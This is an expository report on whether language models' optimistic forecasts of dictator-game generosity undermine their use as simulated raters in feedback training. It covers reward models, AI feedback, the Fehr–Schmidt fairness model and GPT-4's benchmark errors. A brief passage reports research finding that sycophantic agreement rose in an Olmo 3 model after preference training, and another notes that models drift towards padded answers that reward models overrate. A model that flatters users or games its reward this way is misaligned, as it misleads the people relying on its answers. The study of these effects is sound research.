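# Are language models' forecasts of human fairness accurate enough to stand in for human feedback?

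## The dictator game and learning values from simulated raters

The dictator game is an experiment in which one person divides a sum of money with another, who has no say. Economists use it to measure how people weigh their own gain against someone else's. Researchers have described the game to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and asked them to forecast how people would play it. The early forecasts overestimated how generous people are.

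AI developers train their systems partly on human opinion, by paying people to pick the better of two answers. They now give some of that rating work to language models, and the work depends on predicting what people want. If a model overestimates how much people give, that alone doesn't show that it is unfit for the work.

### A game with one decision

Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, gathered the instructions for 108 dictator-game experiments. In one set of instructions, the dictator, called the giver, has an envelope holding ten one-dollar bills. The giver takes as many as they like and leaves the rest for the receiver, another participant, who never learns who the giver was. Giving is the share of the sum that the dictator hands over, from 0 to 100%, so someone who takes seven bills and leaves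 three has given 30%.

Of the 108 experiments, 94 follow this pattern with different sums and wordings. In eight, the receiver also starts with some money and the dictator may take part of it. In the other six, the dictator must give everything or nothing.

In most games, a player's choice depends on both what the player wants and what the player expects others to do. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two people each decide whether to cooperate, and each does best by defecting while the other cooperates. A player who defects may be selfish or may simply expect the other to defect, and the choice alone does not reveal which. In the dictator game the receiver does nothing, so the dictator has no move to predict. Capraro and colleagues chose the game because forecasting its choices means forecasting people's preferences without also having to forecast their beliefs about the other player.

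The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* uses the ultimatum game, in which one player offers another a share of a sum, and both get nothing if the second player refuses. A high offer may come from kindness or from fear of refusal.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which compares models' choices with human ones, lists altruism, fairness norms and concern for one's self-image as the usual explanations for dictator-game giving. A giver who leaves five dollars may care about the stranger, follow a rule that equal shares are fair, or want to feel decent. The game rules out bargaining as a motive but doesn't show which of these preferences led someone to give. It also records what people do when fairness costs them money, which may differ from what they think is right.

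### Learning from comparisons

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing, then to imitate examples of good answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that developers rarely stop there because good examples are expensive to write and because qualities such as tone or harmlessness seldom have one correct answer that a model could copy. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

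Developers therefore collect comparisons, in which a rater sees a question with two answers and picks the better one. In one of the survey's cases, from PRISM, a dataset of 1,500 people's opinions of model answers, the question is who the president of South Africa is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". The rater preferred another model's reply, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and are worth checking.

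The developers use many such picks to train a reward model, a second model that scores each answer, so that the answers raters preferred tend to score higher. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. A shorter method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the picks, without a separate reward model.

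Once the reward model is trained, it scores each new answer in place of the raters. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons it was trained on and still mislead, because training pushes the language model towards answers the reward model overrates. The results can be repetitive or padded text that scores well but that people dislike.

Value learning means inferring what people value from their choices, ratings or comparisons, and feedback training is a practical form of it. Suppose a user asks how to split a $1,000 bonus with a colleague who did less of the work. One draft answer recommends equal halves, and another recommends $700 and $300. If raters keep preferring the equal split in cases like this, the reward model will score equal splits higher and the trained model will tend to recommend them, even though nobody has written down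 a theory of fairness for the system.

Human raters are imperfect too. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain that a rater has to read the conversation and both answers in full, find the passages that correspond, and go back and forth between them before deciding. With long answers, people skim, forget and miss differences. In an experiment with 160 participants, an interface that broke the answers into separate claims raised accuracy by about 5% but added 18 seconds per comparison. Accuracy was measured as agreement with the choices in an existing set of human feedback, which were themselves other people's opinions.

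### How models took over some of the rating

Human comparisons are also expensive, which Liu and colleagues call a main limitation of the approach. Constitutional AI, a method published in 2022 by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, was an influential way to avoid that cost. A model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of written principles. Later, an AI evaluator picks the better of two answers in place of a person, and developers train a reward model on those picks or optimise the language model on them directly. The practice became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Simulated feedback is any rating or comparison that a model produces in place of human raters.

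Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, measured how closely simulated feedback matched human feedback. They prompted GPT-4 to compare pairs of answers to everyday instructions. It agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, close to the 66% rate at which the humans agreed with one another. The full simulator they then built cost $6 per thousand outputs, about a fiftieth of the price of human feedback.

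Despite this apparent parity in agreement, Dubois and colleagues found that a single GPT-4 prompt failed to reproduce the variability of human raters, and that training on its labels went differently from training on human ones. They then used 13 simulated annotators, built from different models and prompts, and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. With those changes, the simulator ranked eleven training methods almost exactly as human feedback did.

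This is good evidence for their purpose, which was to test training methods cheaply. They said explicitly that they were not trying to train a good model on simulated data. That matters here because a bias that affects every method equally leaves the ranking of methods intact but could still change what each trained model recommends. The instructions were also general (the causes of the Great Depression, help with handwriting), and few of the published examples are about who should get what.

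Developers have since trained released models on simulated feedback. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly documented models, describes two uses. In one, GPT-4.1 judged sets of responses, and the developers built preference pairs from its judgements, using the worst response in each set as the rejected one. In the other, a language model scored answers in open-ended chat from 0 to 1 without a reference answer, and the developers used that score as the reward. When Anthropic introduced a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it wrote that Claude produces training data for future versions, including rankings of possible responses.

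People are still part of the process. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks. The practical question is therefore which ratings a model can supply, and with how much human checking.

Whether a model can stand in for human raters probably depends on the task. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, replaced one member of a group of human annotators with a model and checked whether the level of agreement within the group stayed the same. It did for film ratings, within a margin set in advance. They could not show this for labels on the truth of political statements, which doesn't prove that agreement changed but gives no basis for replacing the human. Judgements about fair division could resemble either task.

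### Forecasting, role-playing and judging

Much of the confusion about what language models "know" of human fairness comes from running together three different requests.

One task for a model is to forecast what people will do. Capraro and colleagues gave GPT-4 an experiment's instructions, then asked it to imagine 1,000 people from a named country taking part and to estimate how many would make each choice. For the envelope of ten bills, GPT-4 estimated that about 200 would keep everything and about 350 would split the money evenly. Researchers can check whether such a forecast is right by comparing it with what participants did.

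A researcher can instead ask the model to role-play, answering as a person would. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) casts the model as a decision maker paired with another player and asks it to divide $100, replying with a single whole number. Two other versions of the prompt differ only in calling the decision maker "generous" or "selfish". Each reply is one player's choice, not an estimate of what others would choose. To estimate a population's choices this way, a researcher has to ask many times, perhaps with descriptions of many different people, and look at the spread of replies.

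The remaining request, to judge which of two outcomes is better, is the one that produces simulated feedback. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) reprints the prompt that the developers of Microsoft's Phi-4 model used to label training pairs. GPT-4o is given a conversation and the competing replies, and is told to say which is better, list each reply's faults, and score its accuracy, style and detail from 1 to 5. The prompt mentions no population or human rater. But *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes AI feedback in general as an attempt to replace the preferences human evaluators would have given. By that standard, a judgement succeeds when it matches what people would have picked, even though nobody asked the model to predict that.

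A model could be good at forecasting what people do and bad at judging answers as they would, or the reverse. It might overestimate how many strangers leave money in the envelope and still prefer the same answer about the $1,000 bonus as most human raters, or it might forecast the envelope results perfectly and prefer answers that few raters would choose. The original evidence of optimism comes from forecasts, while training on simulated feedback uses judgements. Anyone who cites that evidence against such training therefore has to show how the forecasts bear on the judgements.

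### The argument in six premises

Capraro and colleagues took a first step towards that connection. They presented GPT-4's overestimate as a contribution to the debate on the alignment problem (how to get AI systems to act in accordance with human values) because the model had failed to infer human preferences accurately. Concluding from this that such models should not stand in for human raters takes six premises.

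1. Language models' forecasts overestimate how much people give.
2. The error persists in newer models and under other ways of asking.
3. It extends to differences between countries.
4. An error about how people behave is an error about what raters are supposed to convey.
5. The error passes through training into the values that a system learns.
6. Developers cannot correct it cheaply.

The first premise has direct support. GPT-4's forecasts of giving averaged 42.4% of the sum, while participants in the same experiments gave 30.6%. In the published version of the study, *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models’ ability to predict* (2025), Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol found the same tendency in GPT-4o and called it an "optimistic bias". Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the argument needs a separate premise that the bias persists in newer models.

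The premise about countries affects how hard the error would be to fix. If models overestimated giving by the same amount everywhere, one adjustment might correct the forecasts for every country. But if they also make countries look more alike than they are, a fault known as compression, an adjustment that is right for one population will be wrong for another.

The fourth premise looks the weakest. Raters say which answer is better, not how much money strangers leave in envelopes. A person who would keep eight dollars of the ten may sincerely believe that an even split is fairer. If so, a model could mispredict how people behave but still correctly predict what they consider fair, which is what feedback is meant to convey.

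There is a precedent for preference data giving a model unwanted traits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked sycophantic agreement, the tendency to go along with what a user says, in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model during training. The rate more than doubled after the stage that used preference pairs, and later training did not remove it. The simulated rater, a GPT judge, does not seem to have been the worse source of the habit, though. It supplied about half of the pairs (125,000), and another 125,000 came from a simple rule that preferred a large model's answer to a small model's. Training on the judged pairs alone produced less sycophancy than training on the rule-made pairs alone.

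Simulated feedback is attractive because it is cheap, so the objection is much weaker if a modest number of human ratings would be enough to find and remove the bias. The six premises are tested in the order listed, because there is little point in tracing an error through training before knowing how large it is and whether current models still make it.

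## The Fehr–Schmidt model of fairness preferences

GPT-4 overestimated how much people give, and identifying what it got wrong about their preferences requires a description of those preferences. The description economists use most was developed to explain a puzzle. People in the ultimatum game reject unfair offers even though they lose money by doing so, yet they accept almost anything when several of them compete for a share of the same sum. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) proposes that some people care only about their own money, while others also have inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs whether they are behind or ahead.

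Take two people, and let x be one's own payoff and y the other person's. Utility, the quantity that a person tries to make as large as possible, is then

U = x − alpha × max(y − x, 0) − beta × max(x − y, 0)

The first bracket is how far the person is behind and the second is how far they are ahead, so at most one is nonzero. Suppose someone with an alpha of 1 and a beta of 0.25 gets $7 while a stranger gets $3. They are $4 ahead, so their utility is 7 − 0.25 × 4 = 6. If they get $3 and the stranger gets $7, they are $4 behind, so their utility is 3 − 1 × 4 = −1.

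Fehr and Schmidt assume that beta is no larger than alpha, because people mind being behind more than being ahead. Their main evidence was a 1989 study by Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman, who had people rank pairs of payoffs for themselves and someone else. Beta is also at least zero, which leaves out people who enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believed that such people exist, but found that including them would hardly change the outcomes of the games they studied. Beta is below 1, since a person with a beta of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar just to shrink their lead by a dollar. Alpha has no upper limit. A person with an alpha of 4 would pay a dollar to cost a richer opponent $1.25, and some people do reject offers close to equal.

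The formula treats equality as the fair outcome. Fehr and Schmidt defended this assumption for laboratory experiments, where strangers arrive as equals and draw their roles at random. The assumption is harder to defend when one person has earned more of the money.

### The dictator's choice

Let the sum be 1 and the gift s, so that the dictator keeps 1 − s. Up to a gift of one half the dictator is ahead by 1 − 2s, and

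U = (1 − s) − beta × (1 − 2s) = (1 − beta) + (2 × beta − 1) × s

Each dollar given therefore changes the dictator's utility by 2 × beta − 1. Beta is multiplied by 2 because giving a dollar narrows the gap by two dollars, since the dictator has one less and the receiver has one more. If beta is below one half, the change is negative and the dictator does best by giving nothing. If beta is above one half, the dictator does best by giving until the shares are equal. At exactly one half, every gift from nothing to an equal split is equally good for the dictator.

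A dictator who gives more than half is behind by 2s − 1, and their utility is (1 − s) − alpha × (2s − 1). Utility then falls by 1 + 2 × alpha for each additional unit given, so nobody gives more than half, and alpha never affects what a dictator does. With the envelope of ten one-dollar bills, someone with a beta of 0.6 gets a utility of 4 from keeping everything and 5 from an even split. Someone with a beta of 0.25 gets 7.5 from keeping everything and 5 from an even split.

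In this model, people whose beta exceeds one half would rather give a stranger a dollar than keep it while they are ahead, and average giving is half the share of such people. The observed average of 30.6% would require 61% of dictators to have this preference, and GPT-4's forecast of 42.4% would require 85%. On the model's terms, GPT-4 overestimated how many people have it.

In real dictator games, many people give amounts other than the nothing or half that the Fehr–Schmidt model predicts. Fehr and Schmidt cite an experiment by Forsythe and colleagues in which about 20% gave nothing, 20% gave half and 60% gave something in between. In another, by Andreoni and Miller, roughly 40% gave nothing, 40% gave half and 20% gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt concede that such data "clearly refuted" the prediction. GPT-4's forecast for the envelope was more realistic than the model in this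 respect, since it had about 450 of 1,000 people giving something other than nothing or half.

Their remedy is to replace the linear term with one in which each further dollar of advantage adds more discomfort than the last. If the discomfort of being ahead is 0.5 × (1 − 2s)², for example, utility peaks at a gift of one quarter, the kind of choice the linear version cannot produce. But with a purely curved term, the small gap that remains near equality causes almost no discomfort, so the last few cents are never worth giving, and the model predicts that nobody splits exactly evenly. Fehr and Schmidt raise this objection against a rival theory by Bolton and Ockenfels, in which people care about their own payoff and their share of the total, and are most comfortable with an average share. Since a large group of dictators does give exactly half, a realistic formula needs both a fixed amount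 of discomfort per dollar of advantage and an amount that rises with each dollar, which adds another parameter for every person.

### How large alpha and beta are

Fehr and Schmidt also proposed a distribution of the two weights across a population. They chose the figures to match behaviour in ultimatum games and did not estimate them statistically.

| Weight | Share of people | Behaviour in the ultimatum game |
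|---|---|---|
| Alpha = 0 | 30% | Accepts any offer |
| Alpha = 0.5 | 30% | Rejects offers below 25% of the sum |
| Alpha = 1 | 30% | Rejects offers below 33% |
| Alpha = 4 | 10% | Rejects offers below 44% |
| Beta = 0 | 30% | Offers 33% |
| Beta = 0.25 | 30% | Offers 44% |
| Beta = 0.6 | 40% | Offers 50% |

The alphas are estimated from responders' rejections. A responder who accepts a share s below one half has a utility of s − alpha × (1 − 2s), and rejecting leaves both players with nothing, a utility of zero. The lowest acceptable offer is therefore alpha / (1 + 2 × alpha). The betas are estimated from the offers proposers make when they know some responders will refuse. Even a completely selfish proposer does best by offering a third, so ultimatum offers overstate how much people would give freely.

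Applied to the dictator game, the table implies that 40% of people split evenly and the rest keep everything, so average giving is 20%. *Social Preferences*, a review by Fehr and Charness (2024), who each helped devise one of the competing theories, also puts typical giving at around 20%. Both figures are well below the 30.6% given in the experiments whose results GPT-4 forecast.

In *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) combined 289 later estimates of the weights from 40 articles. They found an average alpha of 0.467, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.302 and 0.642, and an average beta of 0.331, with a 95% range of 0.266 to 0.396. The 1999 table implies averages of 0.85 for alpha and 0.315 for beta, so the guess for beta is close to the later average, but the guess for alpha looks too high.

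Many of the individual estimates behind these averages violate the model's restrictions, though. Of the 145 estimates of alpha, 57 were zero or negative, and a negative alpha means that someone who is already behind is glad to see the other person get more. Alpha exceeded beta in only 57 of the 140 cases where a study estimated both. The results also depend on the kind of experiment. In games where the other player also made a choice, the simple average was 0.63 for alpha and 0.11 for beta. When one person decided alone, as in a dictator game, the averages were 0.12 and 0.31. Nunnari and Pozzi's explanation for the difference in alpha is that people who face an opponent are partly reacting to how that opponent treats them, and the formula counts their resentment as a dislike of inequality.

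An average beta of 0.331 is also a poor guide to giving. If everyone had exactly that beta, no dictator would give anything, because the model predicts giving only when beta is above one half. Predicting how many dictators give therefore requires knowing how beta varies across people.

*The many Faces of Human Sociality* (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2019) derived three types of people from the data. All three were stable over time, and none was purely selfish. Nunnari and Pozzi give one set of the estimates in Fehr–Schmidt terms, with an alpha of −0.159 for 40.5% of people, −0.065 for 47.4%, and 0.437 for the remaining 12.1%. So nearly nine in ten put some positive value on the other person's money even when they were behind, and only the third group minded being behind in the way Fehr and Schmidt assumed. An earlier version of the paper (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2016) reported that the three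 types substantially improved predictions of what the same people did in other games, and that estimating each person's weights separately added little or nothing.

Researchers using other methods do find selfish people, and the share depends on whom they recruit. Fehr and Charness collected studies that used one common test, in which people choose repeatedly between an equal split and an unequal alternative. Among students, 29% to 58% were selfish and only 7% to 12% were averse to inequality in both directions. In broad samples of the public, 5% to 20% were selfish and 23% to 68% were inequality averse. Much of the early debate about the theory relied on experiments with students.

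### Larger totals and generous extremes

The model cannot explain a dictator who gives away the whole sum, though gifts above one half were practically absent from the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt cite. To give everything, a person would need an alpha below −0.5, which is far outside the permitted range and well beyond even the most generous of Bruhin and colleagues' three types.

A desire to maximize the total payoff, rather than reduce inequality, makes such gifts easy to understand. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022), a review of theories of social behaviour, describes an experiment in which Andreoni and Miller varied the price of giving. In one version, each token the dictator gave up became four for the receiver. Someone with ten tokens who dislikes inequality would give two, leaving both people with eight. Someone who wants the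 largest total would give all ten, leaving the receiver with forty. About 6% of participants behaved like the second person, giving only when the receiver gained more than they gave up. In the standard game, gifts don't multiply, so a person with this motive has no reason to prefer any split over another, including one that gives everything away.

Charness and Rabin proposed a rival theory in which people weigh their own payoff against a measure of social welfare that combines the total payoff with the payoff of whoever has least. One of their tests offered a choice between 400 for each person and an outcome with 400 for oneself and 750 for the other. Anyone with a positive alpha should choose equality, but 69% chose the unequal outcome. That choice cost them nothing, as Fehr and Charness point out, so a selfish person could have made it too. A second test gives stronger evidence, because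 half the participants gave up money to help the other person, choosing 375 for themselves and 750 for the other over 400 each. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, giving up 25 to fall 375 behind requires an alpha of about −0.07 or lower.

According to Capraro and colleagues' review, 97% of choices in Charness and Rabin's experiments were consistent with a concern for social welfare, 75% with inequity aversion and 68% with self-interest alone, which suggests that many of the choices did little to separate the theories. Engelmann and Strobel compared the same theories in 2004 and also found evidence against inequity aversion. A mixture of selfishness, concern for the total payoff and concern for the worst-off fitted their data best. The Fehr–Schmidt formula fitted the data better than Bolton and Ockenfels' did, but only because it often favoured the same outcome as concern for the worst-off.

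Defenders reply that Engelmann and Strobel's roughly 380 participants were undergraduates in economics and business. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt later found that people from outside economics put substantially more weight on equality and less on the total. Fehr and Charness add newer studies of the Danish and Swiss public, in which a sorting method broadly similar to Bruhin and colleagues' placed 37% to 51% of people in an inequality-averse group and 30% to 34% in an altruistic one. This evidence seems a good answer to the claim that inequity aversion is just concern for the worst-off, but it doesn't show that concern for the total is rare, since the altruistic group is also large.

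The dispute matters less for the dictator game, where the total is fixed and a wish to enlarge it can't affect the choice. Charness and Rabin's formula then weighs only the giver's own payoff against the payoff of whoever has least. Like Fehr and Schmidt's model, it predicts a gift of either nothing or exactly half. The two theories make different predictions when a gift creates or destroys value, as when a user asks whether to spend an hour on something that would save a colleague five hours.

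### Taking, leaving and not looking

Some experiments are hard for all of these theories to explain, because the experiments change what people do without changing the payoffs of the options people had been choosing.

List reported the best-known case in 2007, and Capraro and colleagues summarise it in their review. The dictator had $10 and the receiver $5, and the dictator could give up to $5. About 70% gave something, most often $2.50, which makes the two equal. List then gave other dictators the additional option of taking $1 from the receiver. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, people with a beta below one half should take the dollar, and those who would have given $2.50 should still give it, since the new option doesn't make that outcome any worse. Instead, the peak at $2.50 disappeared and the most common choice became giving nothing. Only 20% took the dollar. Bardsley found much the same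 in 2008.

A nonlinear formula can't explain this result, and neither can any other formula that depends only on how much each person ends up with. In such a model, someone who prefers $7.50 each to a split of $10 and $5 must prefer it whether or not a third option is available. The most likely explanation is that keeping everything seems mean when the only alternative is to give, but restrained when taking is also possible. The result matters for forecasts of giving because some of the experiments that GPT-4 forecast allowed taking.

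Dana, Cain and Dawes found in 2006 that some dictators would also pay a dollar to get out of the game. Someone who does this and leaves the receiver with nothing could have kept a dollar more by playing and giving nothing. Under the Fehr–Schmidt model, anyone with a beta below 1 would prefer to do that.

In a further experiment, by Dana, Weber and Kuang, dictators chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for the other person, and $5 each. Under the model, anyone with a beta above 0.2 should prefer the even split, because giving up $1 closes a $5 gap. Fehr and Charness report that 74% chose it, close to the 70% that the 1999 table implies. Dana, Weber and Kuang then hid the other person's payoff behind a button that was free to click. Among dictators who faced the same payoffs as before, only 37.5% chose the even split. Half of the dictators in this group never clicked, and all of those took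 the $6. The model's weights don't explain this result, since anyone with a beta above 0.2 should have clicked.

Psychologists and economists often explain this by saying that people want to think of themselves as fair and avoid finding out that they are not. Exley and Kessler tested this explanation in 2023 by having people divide money between two others, so that selfishness played no part. Across six studies, this removed only 14% to 34% of the information avoidance, though all of it should have disappeared if self-image were the whole explanation. Inattention, confusion and a reluctance to trade one person's interests against another's seem to explain more of the avoidance than self-image does.

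### When only the words change

Wording can affect people's choices even when the options are identical. Ross and Ward found that people cooperate at different rates in the prisoner's dilemma depending on whether the experimenter calls it the "community game" or the "Wall Street game". Fehr and Schmidt replied that the name could change players' expectations without changing their preferences. A friendly name may lead players to expect cooperation from others, and people who dislike inequality are more willing to cooperate when they expect it in return.

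Expectations about other players cannot explain the effect of labels when only one person decides. In the trade-off game, which Capraro, Rand and Tappin used in 2018, a single participant chooses between an allocation that gives three people equal payoffs and one that gives them a larger but unequal total. More people chose the larger total when the researchers labelled it "more generous", and more chose the equal allocation when they labelled it "more fair".

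Capraro, Halpern and Perc conclude that economists need language-based preferences, in which utility depends on how actions are described as well as on their payoffs. Capraro worked on several of the experiments behind this proposal. Not every wording effect has held up. Some researchers found that people in the dictator game are more generous when the money starts with the receiver and the dictator may take it, but at least four other teams failed to find the effect. The evidence is stronger for words that carry a moral judgement, such as "fair" or "generous", than for neutral rewording.

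The Fehr–Schmidt formula takes only the payoffs as input, so it gives the same forecast however the instructions are worded. A language model also takes the instructions as input, so its forecasts could in principle change with the wording as people's choices do.

### What the formula is still good for

Fehr and Schmidt allowed alpha and beta to vary with the situation. They expected people to treat friends differently from business partners, and they accepted that the two weights might partly reflect reactions to other people's intentions. This protects the theory from many of the awkward results, but if the weights shift with the wording or the list of options, then weights measured in one experiment are less useful for predicting behaviour in the next. Bruhin and colleagues successfully predicted behaviour across games, which suggests that the weights do carry over to some extent.

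The assumption that equal shares are fair is easier to fix. Fehr and Charness show that one can keep the formula and measure each person's payoff against what they consider their fair share. In an experiment by Cappelen and colleagues, pairs of people produced a sum together before one of them divided it. Roughly two fifths of participants acted as if equal shares were fair regardless of contribution. About as many acted as if shares should depend on what each person had put in, but not on luck. Most of the rest thought that people should keep whatever they had produced. In the example of the $1,000 bonus and the colleague who did less of the work, two people could have the same beta but disagree about whether $500 or $700 is the fair amount to keep.

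The formula's main achievement is still its answer to the original puzzle. Suppose two responders compete for 3% of a sum, and the proposer keeps the other 97% if either accepts. A responder who hates unfairness can't prevent the unequal outcome by refusing, because the other may accept, so they might as well take the money. Under the 1999 table, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five responders has an alpha of zero and will therefore accept anything. By the final round of the experiment that Fehr and Schmidt wanted to explain, 71% of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero. Fair-minded people can thus behave like selfish ones, and a theory of pure kindness cannot explain why the same people reject low offers when there is no competition.

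Fehr and Schmidt also used the table to explain why groups cooperate when members can punish free riders. They calculated that 61% of randomly drawn groups of four would meet the conditions for this cooperation. This calculation has held up less well than the others because it assumes that people with a high alpha always have a high beta. Nunnari and Pozzi found a correlation of only 0.04 between the two across published estimates.

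Researchers still use the two weights as a common scale, and Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) fitted them to language models' own choices in *LLM economicus?*. The thresholds may be the most useful part for anyone who infers values from behaviour. A person with a beta of 0.3 keeps all ten dollars in the standard game, but gives two if the recipient gets four dollars for each one given, and picks $5 each over $6 for themselves and $1 for the other person. The same preferences would look selfish to an observer who saw only the first choice and fair to one who saw only the last, because each dollar given up reduces inequality by $2 in the first and $5 in the last.

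## How accurate forecasts of dictator-game giving are

A forecast for the dictator game lists the percentage of people expected to make each choice, such as keeping everything or splitting the sum evenly. The observed results take the same form. The two can differ in several ways, and the difference in average giving, the figure people usually quote, captures only one of them.

### Four tests and a correlation

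The simplest test is the error in the mean, which is the forecast average gift minus the observed average. If people give 30% of the sum on average and the forecast is 42%, the error is +12 percentage points. A positive error means the forecast was too optimistic about giving. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel, however. If five people give nothing and five give half, the average is 25%. A forecast that all ten will give a quarter has no error in the mean, although it is wrong about every one of them.

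A measure of the distance between the whole distributions catches that mistake. One such measure is the Wasserstein-1 distance. Let F(x) be the share of people forecast to give x% or less, and G(x) the share who actually did. Then

W₁ = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx, taken from x = 0 to x = 100

The distance is the smallest average amount, in percentage points of the sum, by which the forecast gifts would have to change to match the observed ones. In the example, five forecast gifts have to fall from 25% to nothing and the other five have to rise from 25% to 50%, so the distance is 25 points. The distance is always at least as large as the size of the error in the mean, and the two are equal when every gift has to change in the same direction.

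Coverage is the share of a forecaster's ranges that contain the true figure, and it should match the confidence the forecaster claims. If a forecaster gives 20 ranges, each meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true figure, about 18 should contain it. If only ten do, the forecaster is overconfident, however good the central estimates are.

A forecast is calibrated when the frequencies it predicts match the observed ones. If it predicts that 20% of people will keep everything, about 20% should do so. A forecast can be calibrated for a whole population but not for the groups within it, so the fourth test repeats the comparison for each group. For example, if students give 20% and an equal number of other adults give 40%, a forecast of 30% for everyone is right overall but off by 10 percentage points for each group.

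Researchers often report a correlation instead, a number between −1 and 1 that measures whether the forecasts are higher where the observed figures are higher. Forecasts can have a high correlation and still be far from the observed figures. If people give 10%, 20% and 30% in three experiments and the forecasts are 40%, 50% and 60%, the correlation is 1 even though every forecast is 30 percentage points too high. Correlation doesn't change when every forecast is increased by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number, so forecasts of 20%, 40% and 60% would also have a correlation of 1.

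### How the benchmark works

Nearly all the direct evidence on forecasts of giving comes from one project. In an early draft of their study, *Predict-AI-bility of how humans balance self-interest with the interest of others*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2023) report that they collected the 108 sets of instructions from 38 articles about experiments in 12 countries. They posted a public call on the forums of two professional societies, one for experimental economists and one for researchers who study judgement and decision making, and then searched the literature by hand. Of the 94 standard games, 60 took place in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia or India, and most of the rest in Europe.

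The researchers asked GPT-4 to estimate the choices of 1,000 people and to give an error for each number, in the form X±Y. They deleted the conversation after each experiment so that one forecast could not influence the next. They converted the replies into shares of people giving 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and compared these with the participants' actual choices. Where an article showed the human results only as a bar chart, they measured the height of the bars with graphics software.

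Some of GPT-4's replies were too coarse to convert directly. For a Finnish experiment with 16 euros, GPT-4 estimated that 250 people would give "a moderate amount (5–9 euro)", and it could not restate its answer in steps of 10% while keeping the total correct. The researchers spread the 250 evenly across the range, which would flatten any peak at exactly 8 euros in GPT-4's forecast. Only 11 of the 108 replies needed this treatment, and leaving them out made little difference to the results.

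Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing, the other two chatbots in the first draft, did much worse. Bard mistook the dictator game for the ultimatum game. After being corrected, it produced a table for 1,000 people in which the numbers added up to 11,200.

GPT-4's replies included margins of error, which are needed to test how often its ranges contain the true value. For the envelope of ten bills, it estimated that 200 people (±50) would keep everything and 50 (±30) would leave all ten. But the request did not specify how likely each range should be to contain the true value, so there is no target rate for such a test, and the analysis used only the central estimates. The ranges were probably too narrow for any reasonable confidence level, since ±50 people is ±5 percentage points and the average forecast for the share who keep everything was 12 points too low.

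### Too many people who give everything

Over the 94 standard games, GPT-4's average forecast was about 12 points too high, as the first premise states, and its forecasts were too high in 74 of the games. The observed average of 30.6% is unlikely to be a quirk of the collection, because the standard meta-analysis, *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011), found an average of 28.3% over 616 results from more than a hundred published experiments. It also used regression to separate the effects of differences in the experiments' design. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one reanalysis (Zhang and Ortmann, 2014), which found Engel's results robust except that letting dictators take money made a large difference, where Engel had reported no statistically significant one.

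GPT-4 also overestimated giving in experiments whose results may have been in its training data, which ended in 2021. For the 69 standard games available online before then, it forecast giving of 39.9%, against an observed 29.2%. For experiments in English-speaking countries, the figures were 42.9% and 30.7%. Capraro and colleagues also tested whether six features of an experiment could explain the size of the error, including the length of the instructions, how often other researchers had cited the article and whether the participants were students. None had a statistically significant effect at the 5% level, and together they explained about a tenth of the variation. If GPT-4 had been recalling published results, its forecasts would probably have been more accurate for experiments from frequently cited articles.

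For 41 of the experiments, the researchers could compare the shape of the whole distribution.

| Gift | Observed | GPT-4's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Exactly half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |
| Any other amount | 30.9% | 40.4% |

In the dictator game, people tend to give nothing, half or, to a lesser extent, everything. GPT-4 correctly predicted these three clusters but got their sizes wrong. Its largest error was overestimating how many people give everything. It predicted one in five, but the real share was about one in twelve.

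Among the people the linear Fehr–Schmidt model can describe, GPT-4 forecast the balance between selfish and fair-minded people about right. The model allows only gifts of nothing or half. Of the people who made one of those two choices, 25.9 / (34.7 + 25.9), or about 43%, gave half. In the forecasts, the share was 15.7 / (22.3 + 15.7), or about 41%, so GPT-4 was if anything slightly pessimistic. The average alone had seemed to imply that GPT-4 greatly overestimated how many people have a beta above one half, but these shares don't support that.

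The overestimate of average giving must therefore come from gifts other than even splits. If the 41 experiments had the same averages as all 94, forecasting too many people who give everything raises the forecast average by roughly 13 points, and forecasting too few even splits lowers it by roughly 5. The remaining 4 points come from people who give some other amount. By this estimate, the overestimate of full giving is slightly larger than the whole error in the average.

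However, the comparison of 43% with 41% covers only people who gave nothing or half, which leaves out 39% of the real participants and 62% of the forecast ones. It also measures only the relative size of the two peaks, and GPT-4 made both too small by 10 to 12 points. The result also depends on which experiments are included. Across all 94 standard games, GPT-4 forecast that 23.6% of people would give half and about 22.6% would give nothing, which would raise the forecast share from 41% to 51%. The full set has no matching observed figure, so the comparison over 41 experiments is fairer, but the close agreement may be partly luck.

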